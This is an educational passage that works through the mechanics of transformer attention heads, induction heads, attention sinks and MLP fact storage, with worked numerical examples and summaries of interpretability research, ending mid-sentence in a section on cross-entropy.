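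Here is the column for "creature" with invented numbers, leaving out "A". The scores for "fluffy", "blue" and "creature" itself are 4, 4 and 0, and d_k is 4. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 2 and 0. Raising *e* to these powers gives 7.39, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 15.78, so the weights are about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The mask gives the words after "creature" a weight of exactly 0. If the values are (2, 0) for "fluffy", (0, 2) for "blue" and (1, 1) for "creature", the weighted sum is (1, 1). Adding this to a "creature" vector of (3, 1) gives (4, 2).

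Sanderson and Sun say that dividing by √d_k helps with numerical stability. If the entries of a query and a key were independent random numbers with standard deviation 1, their dot product would have a standard deviation of √d_k, or 11.3 for the 128 entries that GPT-3 uses. Without the division, two scores 11.3 apart would give weights in a ratio of about 80,000 to 1. Softmax is nearly flat there, as a sigmoid is far from zero, so the query and key matrices would get almost no gradient.

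The mask is needed because, during training, the model predicts the next token at every position at once. Without the mask, the vector at "creature" could take in information from "roamed", the word it is supposed to predict.

The lesson warns several times that the adjective example is made up and that the matrices of a trained head are hard to interpret. Sanderson and Sun ask what the query matrix does to words other than nouns and answer, "Who knows."

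Researchers say that the position supplying the query attends to the position supplying the key, so "creature" attends to "fluffy". One sentence in the text version reverses this, describing the embeddings of "fluffy" as attending to those of "creature", which can confuse readers later. The mask makes the correct direction easy to remember, because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so information moves forward in the text.

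### The low-rank value map

In GPT-3, W_Q and W_K each have 128 × 12,288 = 1,572,864 parameters. A full matrix that maps one 12,288-dimensional vector to another would have 150,994,944, or 96 times as many. GPT-3 therefore uses the low-rank factorization described in the section on linear algebra. One matrix reduces the vector to 128 numbers, and another expands these back to 12,288. Together, these two matrices have 3,145,728 parameters.

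This limits what a head can copy. At least 12,160 independent directions in the source vector have no effect on the head's output, and the output always lies in the same 128-dimensional subspace. A head that attends to "fluffy" passes on only a small part of the information in the vector at that position.

Sanderson and Sun call the two matrices "value down" and "value up" and say that these names aren't standard. Most papers call them W_V and W_O, and combine the W_O matrices of all the heads in a layer into one large output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is equivalent to each head adding its own result to the residual stream, as in the lesson.

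The four matrices in a GPT-3 attention head have about 6.3 million parameters in total. The model has 96 heads in each of its 96 attention layers, so attention accounts for just under 58 billion of its 175 billion parameters. Most of the rest are in the MLP layers.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

To find out what trained heads do, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with only one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. They simplified the mathematics by treating the four matrices as two pairs, since the matrices only ever act in pairs. The product of W_Q and W_K, which they call the QK circuit, determines which positions a head attends to. The product of W_O and W_V, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from those positions. In the lesson's example, the QK circuit would match nouns with earlier adjectives, and the OV circuit would turn "fluffy" into a change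 to the noun's vector.

The split explains a strange error in one-layer models. Suppose a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". In both cases it attends to "keep" from the current word, "in" or "at". But the OV circuit receives only "keep", so it raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in either case. The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors like this.

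Most of the heads examined did something simpler than the lesson's example. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, meaning that attending to a token made that token more likely to come next. The heads most like the lesson's adjective head were in slightly larger models, where some heads copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronouns and verb forms.

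### Previous-token heads and induction heads

Some heads mostly ignore meaning and attend to a fixed relative position. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one and adds information about it to the current token's vector. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) points out that this helps join the pieces of a word that the tokenizer has split.

Previous-token heads also make induction heads possible. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text, so that after "A B … A" the model becomes more likely to predict B. In the text "The cat sat down. The cat", A is "cat" and B is "sat". In the first layer, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each position. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the last "cat" matches the key at "sat", which contains the information that the preceding token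 was "cat". The scores below are invented.

| Position | Token | Note from the previous-token head | Score for the last "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | none | 0 |
| 2 | The | start marker | 0 |
| 3 | cat | The | 0 |
| 4 | sat | cat | 6 |
| 5 | down | sat | 0 |
| 6 | . | down | 0 |
| 7 | The | . | 0 |
| 8 | cat | The | 0 |

Softmax gives "sat" a weight of 0.98. The OV circuit then copies "sat" itself rather than the note, raising the probability that "sat" is the next token. If the program adds "sat" to the text, the next query matches the note at "down", and the sentence keeps repeating.

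Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in small models with at least two attention layers. In a one-layer model, the key at "sat" depends only on the embedding of "sat" and its position, so it contains no information about "cat".

The rule works for any A and B, so researchers can test it on random tokens, where neither grammar nor meaning helps. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's score.

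They also argue that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning, which they define as predicting tokens late in a text better than early ones. They studied 34 transformers during training and found that in-context learning improved sharply in a short early period, at the same time as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence is only correlational, so it is much less certain that induction heads cause most in-context learning in them.

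Large models have induction heads. According to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), about 3 percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 30 of 1,024, give on average at least 0.3 of their attention to the token that the induction pattern predicts. Some give it as much as 0.98.

Some induction heads copy whole words instead of single tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found heads that attend to the ends of multi-token words and also contribute to translation. When the researchers switched off the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise copy word for word.

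### Heads that attend to the first token

Softmax weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the text matches the query. If the last word in the example were "dog", all eight scores would be 0 and the head would copy an even mixture of all eight tokens. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied instead attended to the start marker when nothing matched. Suppose the start marker always has a score of 3. Without a match, it gets 74 percent of the attention. When "sat" matches with a score of 6, "sat" gets 94 percent and the marker gets 5 percent.

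Researchers call a token that attracts attention in this way an attention sink. In many models, sinks account for a large share of all attention. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured the share of heads in three Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token at least 80 percent of their attention on average. It was 46 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 percent in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78 percent in the 405-billion-parameter model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7 percent of all attention, and 83 percent in one layer.

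For example, one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. Of the value vectors Barbero and colleagues measured, the start marker's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest, so the head changes the residual stream very little unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

The mask makes the first token a natural choice. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, every later token can attend to the first token, but the first token can't receive information from any of them. So if the first token is always the same marker, its vector is the same in every text.

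Barbero and colleagues think sinks are useful because they keep attention layers from blending all the vectors together. In Gemma 7B, changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt altered the other tokens' vectors much more without the start marker than with it. This experiment alone is weak evidence, because removing a marker that a model was trained with can disrupt it in other ways. In one of their own small models, trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The models they trained on texts of different lengths provide better evidence. Sinks hardly formed with texts of 128 tokens and became much more common with longer ones, where there is more to blend. Models trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as the sink.

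However, sinks may not always be empty. In models that also process images, they can form on uninformative parts of the picture, and according to an analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), they carry global information that influences the output.

In an attention map, the first word can receive most of the weight without being important. To measure each word's contribution, Elhage and colleagues recommend multiplying its weight by the length of its value vector. A weight of 0.74 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes about 0.07, less than the 0.2 contributed by a weight of 0.04 on a vector of length 5.

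### Do attention weights explain a model's output?

People often explain a model's output by highlighting the words with the highest attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. They compared the weights with a measure of how strongly the output depends on each word. For movie reviews, the rank correlation averaged only 0.37, where 1 would mean that both ranked the words in the same order.

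The researchers also searched for different attention weights that would give the same output. In one negative review, the network attended mainly to "waste". When they moved the attention to other words, including "was", the prediction barely changed. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting the words with the most attention is a misleading way to explain it.

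Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. They also object that Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately for each text, without finding a network that would produce those weights itself. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such networks, the weights could not differ as much from the original ones as Jain and Wallace's had. The alternative weights were also less useful when supplied to a simpler network. On movie reviews, that network scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, although the two did equally well on one medical dataset. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, take the middle position that attention gives a noisy indication of which words are important, but nobody should rely on it.

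*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate concerned simple text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. GPT-3, by contrast, has 9,216 heads. One of the difficulties still applies to transformers, though. A recurrent network has already mixed information from neighboring words into each vector before it applies attention, and a transformer has done the same after its first layer. In the induction example, a map of the second layer shows the last "cat" attending to "sat", but not that the match depended on information about the earlier "cat", which the previous-token head had copied into the vector for "sat". Elhage and colleagues say that attention patterns are easy to interpret when heads act alone, but can mislead when one head's output affects another's queries, keys or values.

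In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tried to use attention weights to predict how much a transformer's answer would change if part of the text were removed. Averaging the weights over all heads worked badly for some models. They then removed random parts of 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and used the results to learn a coefficient for how much to rely on each head. With these coefficients, attention predicted the effects on new texts about as well as repeated removals did, using a small fraction of the computation. The weights therefore contain information about influence, but it took experiments on the model to find out which heads to rely on.

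In the second experiment, Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased the attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24 percent in four small models. They expected the models to make better use of earlier text, but found no reliable improvement. They conclude that these tokens help through what their vectors contain rather than how much attention the tokens receive. Since they changed all heads equally and confirmed the increase only over short distances, a particular head could still be important.

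For safety work, an attention map is a good source of hypotheses. A researcher can test a hypothesis by removing a token the head attends to, or by switching off the head, and seeing whether the output changes.

### What has changed since GPT-3

The lesson describes attention as it works in GPT-3 and mentions newer versions only in passing. According to *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, updated in April 2026, models have since changed how they encode position, and most now share keys and values between heads.

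GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding at the start of the residual stream. Newer models typically omit this vector and use rotary positions, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its place in the text. At 10 degrees per token, a query at position 7 rotates by 70 degrees and a key at position 4 by 40. The difference is 30 degrees, the same as for positions 107 and 104, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens. Real models use many different angles at once.

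Most other changes to attention reduce the memory or computation it needs. When a model writes text, the program stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* calls grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, the industry default. Llama 3.2 1B has 32 query heads but 8 sets of keys and values, as Dangal and Shakya note, so it stores a quarter of what it would if each head had its own set. Another method, latent attention, compresses the keys and values before storing them.

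Neither method changes the size of the grid of scores, which grows with the square of the text's length. For a million tokens, a full grid has a trillion entries per head. Sparse attention selects the most relevant earlier tokens and skips the others. DeepSeek introduced its version in V3.2, and *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists others from MiniMax, Qwen and LongCat.

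Linear attention replaces the growing store with a running summary of fixed size. Developers usually combine it with full attention, since a fixed summary can't preserve every detail of a long text. *Foundation Model Engineering* describes Kimi Linear, which has three linear layers for every full one and, according to its developers, needs up to 75 percent less storage. The *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a model based on Qwen3.8-27B with the same ratio, 48 linear layers to 16 full ones. It is not yet clear which design will prevail. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) reports that MiniMax had used linear attention but went back to full attention in its M2 model.

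The same notes describe a change in OpenAI's gpt-oss that deals with attention sinks. Each head's softmax includes an extra learned score that belongs to no token. In the "dog" example, an extra score of 3 would take up most of the attention and copy nothing, so the head wouldn't need the start marker as a sink.

A student who knows the lesson's version can follow most of these changes, because the newer designs still use queries, keys and values. Linear attention layers are the main exception, since they have no grid of softmax weights to display. *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* explains the newer designs with diagrams and is a sensible next step after chapter 6.

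## How facts might be stored in MLP layers

Attention can copy only information that is already in the text. The phrase "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" doesn't mention basketball, so the model has to get the answer from its parameters. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), chapter 7 of the 3Blue1Brown series, uses this example to show how an MLP layer could supply the missing word.

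### A neuron for Michael Jordan

The example assumes that three nearly perpendicular directions, M, J and B, stand for the first name Michael, the last name Jordan and basketball. A vector has a dot product of 1 with M if it represents someone called Michael, and 0 or less otherwise. J and B work the same way. The example also assumes that an attention head has already copied "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so the vector there has a dot product of 1 with both M and J.

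The MLP layer then processes this vector in three steps:

1. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix and adds a bias to each result. Suppose the first row of the matrix is M + J and its bias is −1.
2. It applies ReLU. The resulting numbers are the layer's neurons.
3. It multiplies each neuron by a column of a second matrix and adds up the results, along with another bias. Suppose the first column is B.

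The model adds the total to the residual stream. For the first neuron, the numbers are:

| Name | Dot product with M + J | After the bias | After ReLU | Added to the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 1 | 1 | B |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Alexis Jordan | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Serena Williams | 0 | −1 | 0 | nothing |

The neuron is an AND gate, active only when both names are present. Without the bias and ReLU, a vector encoding only "Michael" or only "Jordan" would receive half as much of the "basketball" direction as a vector encoding both. The column could also include directions for the Chicago Bulls and the number 23, in which case one neuron would supply several facts.

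The gate assumes that M and J are perpendicular and that no vector has a dot product above 1 with either. If M and J overlap slightly, with a dot product of 0.1, the vector for any Michael scores 1.1, and the neuron adds a little of the basketball direction. A vector with a dot product of 2 with M would activate the neuron fully even if it didn't encode Jordan, but the lesson deliberately leaves out values above 1. Some features, such as the days of the week, also don't fit on a single direction.

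### Two thirds of GPT-3

In GPT-3, the first matrix has four times as many rows as an embedding has numbers, or 4 × 12,288 = 49,152. The count for all the MLP layers is:

- one matrix: 49,152 × 12,288 = 603,979,776
- both matrices in a layer: 1,207,959,552
- all 96 layers: 115,964,116,992

The MLP layers have about 116 billion parameters, two thirds of the model's 175 billion. Attention has another 58 billion, and the embedding table and the output matrix have 1.2 billion together. The biases add very few.

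GPT-3 has 4.7 million MLP neurons, each with 24,576 weights across its row and column. If every neuron stood for one person or place, the model could recognize at most 4.7 million people and places and would have no neurons left for anything else. Training would probably lower the loss further by using each neuron for several purposes.

### Rows as keys, columns as values

A neuron's row determines when it is active, and its column determines what it adds. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) call the rows keys and the columns values (unrelated to the keys and values in attention). They studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, collected the 25 passages that most activated each of 160 neurons, and asked graduate students to look for patterns.

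The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and several on average. In lower layers, the passages mostly shared wording, such as the final word "substitutes". In upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as TV shows.

To find out what the columns do, the researchers multiplied them by the output matrix, which gives a score for every token. In the upper layers, a column's top token matched the word that followed the passage that activated its neuron most strongly up to 3.5 percent of the time. That rate is low, but well above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance. One column's top token was "part", which came next in 92 percent of its neuron's top 50 passages, including one that ended "owing in large".

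A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons. The lesson correctly describes what a row and a column do, but a real prediction usually depends on the sum of hundreds of columns.

### Locating and editing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find out where a model looks up a particular fact. They developed a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

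1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all the internal vectors.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved vector and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

In GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject brought back 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. The researchers concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

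To test this, they changed a fact by editing one matrix. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the neuron values at the end of the name as a key and changes what the second MLP matrix returns for it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with values (1, 2) for the Space Needle, and the matrix leaves every vector unchanged. To make it return (3, 1) for that key, we can add the rank-1 matrix with rows (0.4, 0.8) and (−0.2, −0.4). The new matrix, with rows (1.4, 0.8) and (−0.2, 0.6), turns (1, 2) into (3, 1) but leaves the perpendicular key (2, −1) unchanged, so a subject with that key keeps its old facts.

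In a real model, keys overlap, so ROME uses statistics from Wikipedia text to choose the edit that disturbs other keys least. It uses gradient descent to find the new value, an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris". On a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 99.8 percent of the time after editing, up from 22.2 percent. But ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6 percent, so this score alone is weak evidence that the researchers had found where the model stores these facts.

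In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best at the layers where tracing locates a fact, as they should if tracing shows where the fact is stored. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success across layers, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

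Most of the 94.7 percent probably comes from poor results in the last layer, since ROME's average score was above 96 percent in every other layer tested. Those high scores leave little variation for tracing to explain, but they also mean that an edit can succeed in almost any layer, even when tracing places the fact in a different one. All layers add to the same residual stream, so a new value in one layer can outweigh an old one that is still in the parameters. Someone who edits a model to remove dangerous information therefore can't conclude from its new answers that the information is gone.

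### What Google DeepMind could and couldn't explain

The lesson cites a series of posts in which Google DeepMind researchers looked for the lookup mechanism in a real model. In the video of *How might LLMs store facts*, Sanderson says a conversation with one of them, Neel Nanda, inspired the example's layout.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model they found that could match many athletes with their sports. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent. This filter may have let in some lucky guesses. Each prompt began with an example about golf, which showed the format without favoring any of the three sports.

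Google DeepMind found where the main steps happen, counting layers from 0:

1. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 bring the parts of the name together at its last token.
2. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport.
3. Attention heads, above all one in layer 16, copy the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

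A stripped-down version of the model that kept little besides these steps still gave the right sport for 85 percent of the athletes. The sport was also fairly easy to read from the vector when the model was given only the name, so the model looks up the sport whether or not the prompt requires it.

The lesson's example adds "basketball" at "Jordan" but leaves out the third step, how it gets to "of". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes the same general process. Early MLP layers add many attributes to the subject's last token, and attention later extracts the relevant one. The attention heads that do this often store links between subjects and attributes in their own parameters, so facts aren't stored only in MLP layers.

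Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that several independent mechanisms add to the score of the right answer. Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of". Suppose one head adds 2 to the scores of words related to the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy", and another responds only to "country" and adds 2 to "Italy", "France" and "Spain". "Italy" wins with 4, although neither head could pick it out alone. If a researcher switched off one head and the model still answered "Italy", they might wrongly conclude that the head hadn't contributed.

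What the Google DeepMind team could not explain was how the roughly 50,000 neurons in MLP layers 2 to 6 match names with sports. They began with the idea from the lesson, that individual neurons act as AND gates on the two names. Google DeepMind tested a version in which many such neurons work in parallel, each supplying all the facts about an athlete, and found strong evidence against it:

- Cutting the connections between the five MLP layers made the predictions noticeably worse. If every neuron worked directly from the names, these connections shouldn't matter.
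- The researchers switched off neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another, except for his draft year and an Olympic year.
- They measured how much more a neuron responds to a full name than its responses to the two parts would predict. The lesson's neuron scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while a purely linear one scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Among neurons with a direct effect on the answer, the neuron's own nonlinear function typically produced only about 23 percent of this excess. Earlier layers had already done most of the work.

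Using several layers can help avoid false matches between names and sports. Suppose a basketball neuron adds a score for the first name to a score for the last name and activates above a threshold. If it activates for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also activate for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, because the two pairs of names have the same total score. The team therefore considered a process like hashing in computer science. Early layers would scramble each name into a vector almost perpendicular to every other name's, and later layers would match these vectors with sports.

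In its pure form, this theory is wrong too. A player's sport becomes gradually easier to read from layer to layer, whereas pure scrambling would hide it until the lookup began. But the MLP layers do remove much of the simple additive relationship between names, so the theory may be partly right. The team also found a neuron that is more active for baseball players, and removing it raised the loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron isn't specific to baseball, though, since it also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

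Google DeepMind later argued that there may be no simpler explanation. An image classifier can detect edges as an intermediate step because many images share them, but one athlete's sport tells you almost nothing about the sport of an athlete with a different name. A network that memorizes athletes' sports therefore needs no meaningful intermediate steps. Each neuron is then a table with a number for every athlete, and training makes the tables add up to the right answers. The argument is weaker where there are patterns to learn, and even names give some hints about sports.

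In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) construct, without any training, MLP layers that return a given set of facts. This is stronger evidence that MLP layers can store facts than the lesson's single neuron, but trained models may store them differently.

### More features than dimensions

The Google DeepMind team chose facts about people partly because they expected to find superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to studies of word vectors, and a small model published in 2022 demonstrated it.

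Three features in a plane are enough to show how it works. Let A be (1, 0), B be (−0.5, 0.87) and C be (−0.5, −0.87), so that each pair is 120 degrees apart. If only A is present, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. The network recovers the right answer despite the overlap. If A and B are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the results after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features look half as strong as they are.

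Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. In 12,288 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.009. If 100 other features are present at full strength, their overlaps with a given feature add up to a typical error of 0.009 × √100 = 0.09, which is small compared with 1. With 10,000 other features, the error would be 0.9, enough to hide the feature.

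The lesson suggests that superposition may explain why larger models perform so well, since a space with ten times as many dimensions has room for far more than ten times as many ideas. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that error falls more slowly than this capacity grows. In a small model that represented all its features with overlaps, doubling the number of dimensions roughly halved the loss, because the squared overlaps shrink at that rate. Four families of open language models fit the same pattern.

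### The corrected demo

To show how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space, Sanderson started with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and ran a program that nudged them toward being perpendicular to each other. In the video, every angle appears to end up between 89 and 91 degrees. The text version of the lesson retracts this result, and a short calculation shows that it is impossible.

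For N vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the squares of all N² dot products add up to at least N²/m. In the demo, this is 10,000²/100 = 1,000,000. Each vector's dot product with itself is 1, which accounts for 10,000 of the total. The remaining 990,000 must come from 10,000 × 9,999 = 99,990,000 dot products between different vectors, an average of 0.0099. At least one pair must reach this average, so its cosine has a size of at least √0.0099 = 0.0995. The general formula is the Welch bound:

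largest |cosine| ≥ √((N − m) / (m(N − 1)))

A cosine of 0.0995 means that some pair must lie along lines at most 84.3 degrees apart, well outside the range shown in the video. The smallest angle must in fact be less than that because, as Liu and colleagues note, vectors in m dimensions can meet the bound exactly only if there are at most m(m + 1)/2 of them, which is 5,050 in 100 dimensions. If every angle had to be between 89 and 91 degrees, the bound would allow only 103 vectors.

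The calculation also helps explain what went wrong. For random vectors in 100 dimensions, the average squared cosine is already 0.01, so the program could barely lower it. It could only make most pairs more perpendicular by making a few much worse. For example, 100 vectors could crowd along each of 100 perpendicular axes. Then 99 percent of pairs would be exactly perpendicular, and the other 1 percent would be parallel. Sanderson and Sun report that some pairs had indeed ended up with dot products near 1 or −1, out of sight at the edges of the plot, because the program hardly penalized them. (The correction mentions 100,000 vectors at one point, but the demo had 10,000.)

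The general claim behind the demo is still true. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma says that N points can be projected into a space whose dimension is proportional to log(N)/ε², while every distance changes by at most a factor of about 1 ± ε. Vectors that start out perpendicular stay nearly perpendicular, so the number of nearly perpendicular vectors can grow exponentially with ε²m, where m is the number of dimensions and ε is the largest cosine allowed. But this growth makes little difference until ε²m is large.

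| Dimensions (m) | Allowed angles | ε²m | Vectors that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89° to 91° | 0.03 | at most 103 |
| 100 | 85° to 95° | 0.76 | at most 412 |
| 12,288 | 85° to 95° | 93 | over 40 billion |

The last figure comes from a viewer, Nick Yoder, whose calculations appear in the correction. It is easy to check. In 12,288 dimensions, the probability that two random vectors are more than 5 degrees from perpendicular is about 4 in 10²². Forty billion vectors form 8 × 10²⁰ pairs, so the expected number of pairs outside the tolerance is only about 0.3. A random set of that size would therefore often have no such pairs, and Yoder estimates that more than 10¹⁷ vectors could fit with a better arrangement.

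A tolerance of 5 degrees is realistic for some models. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) used the embeddings of dozens of models to estimate how large a cosine they allow between unrelated tokens. For one group, the limit was mostly about 0.09 or less, which is close to a 5-degree tolerance (the cosine of 85 degrees is 0.087). The other group allowed more than 0.2, and its embeddings weren't close to perpendicular. It is only a hypothesis that features inside a model follow the same limits as its embeddings.

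### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

If a model stores features in superposition, researchers have to find the directions before they can study them. A sparse autoencoder learns to do this by turning a vector x from the model into a list of features f and rebuilding the vector from them:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

rebuilt x = W₂f + b₂

loss = squared error of the rebuilt x + λ × sum of f

The last term penalizes active features, and researchers choose λ to set how strongly. In the three-feature example, the vector (1, 0) equals both A and 2A + B + C. The first description has a penalty of λ and the second 4λ, so training favors the simpler one. The columns of W₂ are the directions the autoencoder has found.

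Guha points out that researchers extracted millions of understandable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions, and considers this direct evidence of superposition. The result is good evidence that directions can be more useful than neurons. The number of features is less informative, because researchers decide in advance how many an autoencoder can have.

An autoencoder also can't show how an MLP layer computes a fact. It might find features for "Michael", "Jordan" and "basketball" without revealing how the first two produce the third. Researchers therefore train transcoders, which imitate the MLP layer itself with a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

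In 2025, Anthropic used a version of this method to draw attribution graphs. Its transcoders replace all the MLP layers together, and each feature can contribute to several later layers. The graph for a prompt shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the predicted token. In the Michael Jordan example, the graph might link the two names to a feature for the athlete, and that feature to basketball.

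Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reproduced the method. Its best set of transcoders averaged about 79 active features and had a token accuracy of 59 percent. The graphs therefore describe an imperfect copy of the model, and researchers still have to test the graphs on the original.

Researchers may also be able to trace circuits without a copy. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a model's computation with about as few of its own MLP neurons as sparse autoencoder features, and they traced circuits directly through those neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly defends the older approach of reading a neuron's row as a key and its column as a value. Neurons with several meanings may be less of an obstacle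 than the lesson implies.

Newer experiments partly support the idea of a Michael Jordan neuron. For many people, places and other entities, especially well-known ones, activating a single neuron is enough to make a model answer questions as if the prompt were about that entity. These neurons also respond to misspelled names and names in other languages, so they are not simple AND gates on two tokens. The facts may also be stored elsewhere, with the neuron only triggering later layers that supply them.

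## What the explainers say and omit about how language models are trained

A language model can link Michael Jordan with basketball only because training adjusted its parameters on text that mentions both. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of existing text. Sanderson and Sun note in their short introduction to language models that reading GPT-3's training data day and night would take a person over 2,600 years.

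The lesson also explains how a text predictor can act as a chatbot. The program writes the beginning of a script in which a user talks to an AI assistant, inserts the user's question, and has the model predict the assistant's lines.

The lesson says little about the training text except that it typically comes from the internet. Karpathy (2025) shows how much developers select that text in *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, using the example of FineWeb, a public dataset of about 15 trillion tokens that the company Hugging Face built from web pages. Hugging Face dropped blacklisted sites, removed menus and layout code, and kept only pages that a classifier rated as mostly English. It then removed duplicates and personal information. Each filter changes what the model learns to predict, so a developer who removes Spanish pages will probably get a model that is bad at Spanish.

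### Cross-entropy as a compression cost

The pretraining loss is called cross-entropy. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of p, the loss is −ln p. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20* (2025) lists the logarithms for several probabilities. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

Sanderson's lessons from June and July 2026 explain where the logarithm comes from, starting with compression. 量子位's *别争了！香农老婆，才是世界上第一个大语言模型* (2026), a recap of the first lesson by a Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI, describes a robot that receives four instructions: up, down, left and right. A fixed code needs two bits (zeros or ones) for each. If some instructions are more common than others, giving them shorter codes saves space. Suppose that half of the instructions are "up", a quarter are "down", and "left" and "right" make up an eighth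 each. The codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 then have an average length of

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits

The length of each code is −log₂ of the instruction's probability, so an instruction with probability 1/8 gets a code of 3 bits. The average length is the entropy. According to the source coding theorem, which *Coding Theory* explains, no code can have a shorter average length if the instructions are independent.

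The subtitle of Sanderson's second lesson asks what it costs to compress data when the assumed probabilities are wrong. The robot can illustrate this too. If it really moves in all four directions equally often, the code above averages (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits, although the fixed code would need only 2. The 2.25 bits are the cross-entropy, and the extra 0.25 is the cost of the wrong probabilities. In general, if p(x) is the true probability of x and q(x) the assumed one,

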